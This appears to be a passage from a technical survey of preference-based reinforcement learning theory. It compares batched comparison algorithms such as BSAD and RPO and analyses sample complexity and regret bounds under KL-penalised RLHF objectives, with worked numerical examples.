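BSAD needs batches because the better action can lose most comparisons between single trajectories. In a version of Xu and colleagues' example, action a earns 10 with probability 10% and 0.95 otherwise, while b always earns 1. Action a averages 1.855, but a single trajectory from a wins only 10% of the time. In a batch of M trajectories, with M up to 100, one payoff of 10 is enough for a to win, so a wins with probability 1 − 0.9^M. Up to constants, the number of trajectories needed to identify the winner is M divided by the square of the distance between this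 probability and 1/2.

| Batch size M | Action a wins | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | learner picks b |
| 4 | 34% | learner picks b |
| 7 | 52% | 14,900 |
| 10 | 65% | 440 |
| 20 | 88% | 140 |
| 40 | 99% | 170 |
| 100 | almost always | 400 |

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulation. With M = 2 and M = 4, BSAD ended with a suboptimal policy. With larger batches, it found the best policy, and the number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose as M grew.

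A batch size of order D²/Δ² is provably always large enough, where D is the largest possible trajectory reward and Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other. In the example this is about 140, so a person would have to judge 280 trajectories to give a single answer. Choosing a safe batch size also requires Δ, or a lower bound on it, which is rarely available when the rewards are unknown.

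With batches of this size, BSAD finds the best policy with high probability after on the order of

SA³H³D²·log(1/δ)/(Δq)²

episodes, ignoring other logarithms. Here q is the highest probability with which any policy can reach a state, and Δq is the smallest product of an action's gap and its state's q. A state that no policy can reach in more than one episode in ten may therefore multiply the bound by 100, whereas it would multiply MOCA's main term by about 10. In the two-step problem of Wagenmaker and colleagues, however, q is 1 for the rare state s₂, because the costly action always leads there. BSAD's bound doesn't grow as p shrinks, so it avoids the trap.

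According to a short remark in the paper, BSAD can be used as a low-regret learner. For a run of T episodes, the designer sets δ = 1/T, lets BSAD explore, and then plays its output policy. If exploration takes c·log T episodes, it adds at most cD·log T to the regret. BSAD returns the wrong policy with probability about 1/T, which adds only about D to the expected regret. Regret is therefore logarithmic in T. Explore-then-commit usually gives a rate of T^(2/3) because the output policy still has a gap of ε, but BSAD is designed to find the exact best policy, which has no gap.

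An algorithm that ignores losses at first can thus still have very low regret on a fixed problem, but the run may have to be extremely long. With c = 10,000 and D = 1, the bound c·log T falls below 10√T only after about 400 million episodes.

In a small two-step problem based on the paper's example, BSAD did better than the tested versions of P2R and REGIME and a batched version of PEPS with various fixed exploration lengths. It performed almost as well as Q-learning with numerical rewards. BSAD took 0.17 seconds of computing time, compared with 5.9 for P2R and 4.6 for REGIME. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning and that reward models may be unnecessary. The evidence is too weak to support these conclusions, because a person who compares the averages of large batches without error provides much better information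 than real annotators do, and the researchers built the test problem to show why batches are necessary.

### Random exploration with and without a target

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because one of their algorithms, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), has a version for each criterion. They assume rewards that are linear in d features and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, the learner estimates the reward weights by maximum likelihood and draws random weights. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a nearly optimal policy for the drawn weights. The learner runs this policy and the previous round's policy and asks for a comparison.

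The low-regret version centres its random weights on the current estimate, so it mostly plays policies that look good. The pure-exploration version centres them on zero and uses its estimates of the reward only at the end, to compute the policy it outputs. In both versions, the weights vary most in directions where the learner has little data.

Ignoring logarithms, the low-regret version has regret of order at most √(κd³T), and the pure-exploration version outputs a policy with a gap of order at most √(κd³/T). The pure-exploration version may lose a constant amount in every round, yet its bound is no better than the one a designer gets by mixing the policies of the low-regret version. Its advantage is that the designer gets a single policy instead of a mixture. With either version, on the order of κd³/ε² rounds are enough to reach a gap of ε, which is about 1.9 million rounds when d = 5,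 κ = 150 and ε = 0.1. These are upper bounds, so one version could still be much faster than the other on a particular problem.

The regret in these bounds covers only the two policies the learner compares in each round. The reinforcement learning algorithm may try many others before it finds a policy for the drawn weights, and neither bound includes those trials. Omitting them is reasonable if the search takes place in a simulator, but not if users experience every policy the algorithm tries.

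LRPO-OD, the batched algorithm from the same paper, uses experimental design to choose its questions. It summarizes the feature differences of its trajectory pairs in a matrix whose determinant grows as the pairs cover more directions. It collects pairs without updating its estimate until the determinant has grown by a fixed factor. It then builds a second matrix from the questions asked so far, repeatedly choosing the pair that would most increase this matrix's determinant. It stops when the questions cover the features as well as asking about every collected pair once would. If features are scaled so that each trajectory's feature vector has norm at most 1, and a batch ends when the determinant doubles, a run of a million rounds with d = 5 needs at most about 90 batches.

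LRPO-OD has nearly the same regret bound as RPO, but the paper proves no separate bound for an output policy. The determinant also leaves out the factor p(1 − p). In the example with a single weight, the design would choose a pair with a difference of 10 over one with a difference of 2.4, although the answer would provide only about a hundredth as much information. The analysis accounts for this through κ, as REGIME's does. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues chose the simpler matrix because updating it takes little computation and they expect κ to reappear in the regret bound anyway.

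The experiments ran the low-regret version of RPO and the batched algorithm on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. The answers to the preference questions came from the task's built-in reward. Over 10 runs, RPO and the batched algorithm, with and without experimental design, came close to a standard algorithm that observes the true reward. The version with experimental design performed best and asked far fewer questions. These results support choosing questions by design, but the experiments left out the pure-exploration version, so they don't show whether ignoring losses would have been faster.

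Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether the two criteria need separate algorithms. A lower bound could settle this by showing that, on some problem, every low-regret learner needs more comparisons than a learner that explores without regard to losses. None of the preference-based papers discussed here proves such a bound.

The two-step example suggests that such a bound should exist. If rewards in different states are unrelated, an answer can reveal the better final action in s₂ only if at least one of the two trajectories passes through s₂. The learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² such answers, because each provides at most 0.25 units of information about a reward difference. If both trajectories start with the safe action, at least one of them reaches s₂ with probability at most 2p, and every deliberate visit still incurs a loss of 1. The calculation then gives the same result as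 with numerical rewards, up to constants, including the limit on how large the advantage can become for a learner with √T regret.

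## What changes when the objective includes a KL penalty

All the guarantees so far measure a loss of reward or of the chance of winning a comparison. Engineers who tune a language model usually maximise something else. They start from a reference policy π₀, typically the model as it was before it learned from preferences, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

J(π) = E[r] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π₀).

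Here E[r] is the average reward under π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over responses a drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if π ever gives a response that π₀ never gives. A small η means a strong penalty.

The policy that maximises J has a simple formula,

π_η(a) = π₀(a)·e^(η·r(a))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, π₀ gives each half the time, and η = 2. Then π_η gives the better response 88% of the time, and its J is 0.717. A policy that always gives the better response earns the full reward of 1 but pays a penalty of 0.347, so its J is only 0.653.

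Regret and ε-optimality are defined as before, with J in place of the value. The penalised gap of π is J(π_η) − J(π), and penalised regret is the sum of these gaps over all rounds. Using penalised regret instead of ordinary regret can reverse the ranking of two policies. Over 10,000 rounds, always giving the better response loses no reward but has a penalised regret of about 635, while playing π_η loses about 1,190 in reward but has no penalised regret.

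### Why small errors cost so little

Taking logarithms in the formula for π_η expresses the reward through π_η, π₀ and Z. Substituting that into J gives an identity that Kang (2026) uses in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*:

J(π_η) − J(π) = KL(π‖π_η)/η.

The penalised gap therefore measures how far the learner's probabilities are from one particular set of probabilities.

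A learner that has estimated the rewards can play the policy that would be best if its estimates were right. Let e be the largest difference between its errors on any two responses. (An error that is the same for every response does no harm, so comparisons are enough.) The learner's log-odds between any two responses are then off by at most ηe, its KL divergence from π_η is at most (ηe)²/8, and its penalised gap is at most

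ηe²/8.

The square comes from the curvature of J. The penalty ensures that a small error in the rewards causes only a small change in the policy, and because J is almost flat near its maximum, that change lowers J very little. Without the penalty, an error of 0.1 can make the learner switch completely to a response that is worse by 0.1. With the penalty and η = 2, the same error lowers J by at most 0.0025.

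After n answers, the error in the estimated reward is typically of order 1/√n. The penalised gap scales with η times the square of this error, so it is of order η/n. Summing η/t over rounds t = 1, …, T gives regret of about η·log T, and reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of η/ε answers. The usual √T and 1/ε² rates come from the same calculation when the gap scales with the error instead of its square.

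The penalised gap is also never larger than e, so the squared bound is an improvement only when e is below 8/η. For η = 2, this holds for every possible error when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but for η = 1,000 it holds only for errors below 0.008.

### Fast rates online

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, turn this calculation into a regret bound. In the single-step case, their learner adds an exploration bonus to its estimated rewards and plays the policy that maximises the penalised objective under the raised estimates. Its penalised regret is at most of order η·d·log(NT), where d is the eluder dimension of the class of possible reward functions and N is the number of functions in it. The learner's estimates are accurate only for the kinds of responses it has sampled, and the bonus is meant to keep them from being too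 low. If they are never too low, the penalised gap is at most η times their squared error averaged over the learner's own responses, which is the error its data reduce.

For episodes of H steps, Zhao and colleagues prove a regret bound of order ηH²·d·log T, ignoring its dependence on the size of the function class. The class must contain the true action values, and a one-step lookahead from any member must also give a member. They credit Tiapkin and colleagues with an earlier sample complexity result of order H⁵S²Aη/ε for learners that explore freely, with finite numbers of states and actions. Both results assume numerical rewards. Zhao and colleagues say their methods extend readily to comparisons, but don't carry out the extension.

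The other fast rates in this section apply only to the single-step case. That case includes a chatbot whose raters compare complete answers, since a whole answer can count as one action, but not a conversation in which the user's unpredictable replies act as random transitions.

In the single-step case, a learner can achieve regret logarithmic in T from comparisons, and it may not need an exploration bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, then treats the estimate as exact and plays the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any such policy gives each response at least e^(−η) times its probability under π₀. The penalty therefore keeps the learner exploring every response that π₀ might give. A version that uses win probabilities has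 the same regret rate.

However, the bounds grow exponentially in η. The offline theorem requires on the order of 6η·e^(2η+1)/ε comparisons, multiplied by a coverage factor and the logarithm of the number of reward functions. The factor 6η·e^(2η+1) is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5. The simulations used η = 1, where greedy sampling did only slightly worse than learners with a bonus.

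Another limitation is that the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from π₀ in every round, but the regret counts only the first. In the two-response example, π₀ has a penalised gap of 0.217, so counting both responses would add at least 2,170 to the regret over 10,000 rounds and make it linear, as would happen with any fixed base policy that isn't optimal.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* by taking the second response from the previous round's policy, as Wu and Sun do. Counting both responses therefore only about doubles the regret. Their learner uses a bonus, and its regret bound is also logarithmic in T.

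### Other penalties

The result of Wu, Shi and colleagues covers a family of penalties called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(π(a)/π₀(a)) over responses a drawn from π₀, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x·log x gives the KL penalty used so far. The theorem requires that π₀ gives every response a nonzero probability, that the derivative f′ has an inverse, and that f′ is undefined at zero. The last condition rules out the plain chi-squared penalty, f(x) = (x − 1)², but allows its sum with the KL penalty.

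The choice of f changes the regret bound through a constant, the largest value of 1/(x·f″(x)) over the ratios x = π(a)/π₀(a) that can occur. This constant is 1 for the KL penalty and below 1 for the sum of KL and chi-squared. For forward KL, which swaps the two policies and penalises KL(π₀‖π), it equals the largest ratio, so if a candidate policy makes some response 50 times as likely as π₀ does, the bound is at least 50 times as large as with the ordinary KL penalty.

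The same paper has a second algorithm for someone who cares only about the final policy. It explores where the best policy is most sensitive to changes in the reward, which avoids computing a bonus in every round. Its output has a penalised gap of order 1/T, compared with (log T)/T from mixing the policies of the low-regret learner. This improves the rate by only a factor of log T, and the algorithm's main advantage is that it is easier to run.

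### Fast rates from a fixed data set

With a fixed data set, the penalty changes which problems a learner can solve. In the earlier example, the data collector always chose a, so no learner could find out whether b was better. If the collector's policy is also the reference policy, choosing b has an infinite penalty, and the best policy under J is to choose a. The learner can therefore solve the penalised problem without knowing whether b is better.

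The offline results use this link by assuming that π₀ produced the recorded responses. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that a pessimistic learner reaches a penalised gap of ε using on the order of η/ε records, multiplied by factors that depend on the reward class and on how well the data cover π_η. They also prove a lower bound showing that some dependence on this coverage is unavoidable, and they obtain a similar rate for comparisons.

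Their result needs no coverage condition when f is strongly convex, meaning that f″ never falls below some positive constant. The KL penalty's f is not strongly convex because f″(x) = 1/x approaches zero as x grows, so the penalty for making a rare response much more common is comparatively small. With η = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under the KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. Under the chi-squared penalty the limit is 1 + η/2 = 6, so the best policy stays close to the data. For forward KL, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) establishes the 1/ε rate when the data cover the best policy.

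Curvature doesn't remove the difficulty of learning from nearly certain answers. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) allows rewards between 0 and B, and its offline bound contains a factor of e^B, which is of the same order as κ. The paper mainly covers raters whose answers are randomly flipped to protect their privacy. If a quarter of the answers are flipped, n answers give about as much information as n/4 unflipped ones, but the penalised gap still shrinks at a rate of 1/n.

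### How much reward the learner still loses

A small penalised gap doesn't guarantee a small loss of reward. Let π⋆ be the policy with the highest reward, and suppose that π is ε-optimal in J. Since π_η maximises J, J(π) is at least J(π⋆) − ε. Writing out both sides gives

V⋆ − V(π) ≤ ε + [KL(π⋆‖π₀) − KL(π‖π₀)]/η ≤ ε + KL(π⋆‖π₀)/η.

If π₀ gives the best response with probability p, then KL(π⋆‖π₀) is log(1/p), which is 1.6 when p is one in five and 13.8 when p is one in a million. More data reduce ε but not the second term, so getting an ordinary gap of order ε from this bound requires η of order 1/ε. The number of answers needed, η/ε, then becomes 1/ε² again.

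Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* that, for finite numbers of prompts and responses with numerical rewards, no algorithm can avoid the factor of η unless η is large. Up to logarithms, the best achievable penalised gap after n records is ηM/n for η up to √(n/M) and √(M/n) for larger η, where M is the number of prompts times the number of responses times a coverage coefficient. A gap of ε therefore requires the smaller of ηM/ε and M/ε² records. The two are equal at η = 1/ε, so the penalty stops reducing the number of records needed at that point, which is also where it becomes weak enough for the ordinary gap to be small.

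With four prompts, five equally likely responses to each and a coverage coefficient of 5, M is 100. For a penalised gap of 0.01, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the trade looks like this:

| η | Records needed | Bound on the ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.012 |

The bound for greedy sampling is much worse. If we allow half the error for each of the two terms, guaranteeing an ordinary gap of at most 0.1 here requires η to be about 32, and the factor e^(2η) in the bound then exceeds 10²⁷.

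Summing the inequality over T rounds bounds ordinary regret by the penalised regret plus T·KL(π⋆‖π₀)/η. If η is fixed, the second term grows linearly in T. Keeping that term of order √T requires η of order √T. The logarithmic bound on penalised regret has a factor of η, which then becomes a factor of √T.

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that the growth rate of the penalised regret changes when η reaches about √(T/K). With K responses and numerical rewards, the regret is at most of order ηK(log T)² below this threshold and, up to logarithmic factors, √(KT) above it. Lower bounds nearly match both rates. In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, the largest regret over the tested problems grew like √T without a penalty. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, especially for smaller η.

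The logarithmic factors can cancel the advantage at an even smaller η. For K = 10 and a million rounds, the threshold √(T/K) is 316, but if we ignore the constants in the two upper bounds, ηK(log T)² exceeds √(KT·log T) once η is above about 6. Ji, Zhao and colleagues suspect that one of the logarithms comes only from their proof method. At η = 6, with ten equally likely responses, the inequality still allows a loss of 0.38 in reward per round.

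### A regret that stops growing

Kang obtains faster rates than these by using a different measure, "temperature-zero regret". It measures only the regret of the response that the learner's fitted reward function ranks highest, and excludes that of the randomised policy that generates responses for comparison. For greedy learning from comparisons, Kang proves that the expected total of this regret stays bounded however long the learner runs, and that learning from a fixed data set takes only on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons to reach a gap of ε.

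The main condition is a uniform margin. For every prompt and every reward function in the class, one response must beat all the others by at least a fixed amount. The class must also contain the true reward and be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of functions can approximate all of it. Under these conditions, a reward function that ranks the wrong response first differs noticeably from the true one. The probability of choosing such a function falls exponentially with the number of answers, so the sum of these probabilities is finite.

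With two responses and η = 2, the three kinds of regret grow at different rates for the same learner. Its temperature-zero regret stops growing once it reliably ranks the better response first. Its penalised regret keeps growing like log T while it refines its probabilities. Even with bounded regret in Kang's sense, the learner keeps giving users the worse response about 12% of the time, so its ordinary regret grows linearly.

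The margin condition is hard to satisfy for text because two answers that differ by a comma should have almost the same reward, and a model that can give one can usually give the other. Kang says the condition should apply to candidate responses that users can reliably tell apart. That is more plausible when the learner picks from a short list than when it can write any answer.

### Whether J is the real goal

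The fast rates are useful if a designer wants to maximise J itself. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons to want this. Training on preferences often weakens abilities a model already had, and a policy that maximises reward alone may always give the same response, which is unsuitable for a model meant to generate varied text. Wu, Thareja and colleagues add that measuring progress by J evaluates the learner on the same function it optimises.

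On this reading, exploring and performing well conflict less. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' two-step problem, a low-regret learner rarely took the action that lost 1, although that action led to the state the learner needed to test. Suppose π₀ takes both first actions equally often, η is 2, and what follows each action is worth about the same. The best policy under J then takes the losing action in about 12% of episodes. A learner following this policy has no penalised regret and visits the state it needs to test 10,000 times within about 84,000 episodes, however rarely the safe action leads there.

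A designer who wants to maximise J can therefore ask for low regret and give up little in the final policy, but one who asks only for a good final policy may give up much more in regret. If a learner needs 100/ε rounds to reach a penalised gap of ε, and no round loses more than 1, exploring first and then committing gives a regret bound of about 20,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 1,400 for a learner with regret 100·log T. If users see the responses during training, and J describes what they should get, it makes sense to require low regret from the start.

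The penalty may instead be a substitute for something the designer can't measure well. A common worry is that the fitted reward is unreliable for responses unlike those in the data, and a policy trained on it will exploit the errors. More data reduce this problem, so the designer should weaken the penalty as the data grow. Letting η grow brings back the usual √T regret and 1/ε² sample complexity, and the designer should state the target in terms of reward, as either ordinary regret or an ordinary gap. If the final system will use only the top-ranked response, Kang's criterion, a form of simple regret, is the right measure.

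The case for a fixed η is stronger when the penalty protects something that the raters' answers don't capture, such as skill at mathematics in a model tuned for polite conversation. More comparisons of politeness would not make it safe to drop the penalty. But KL divergence is a crude measure of lost skill, since it penalizes a harmless change of style as much as an equally large shift in probability towards wrong answers. A designer worried about lost skill could test the skill directly and report the result alongside the reward, instead of relying on a small gap in J.
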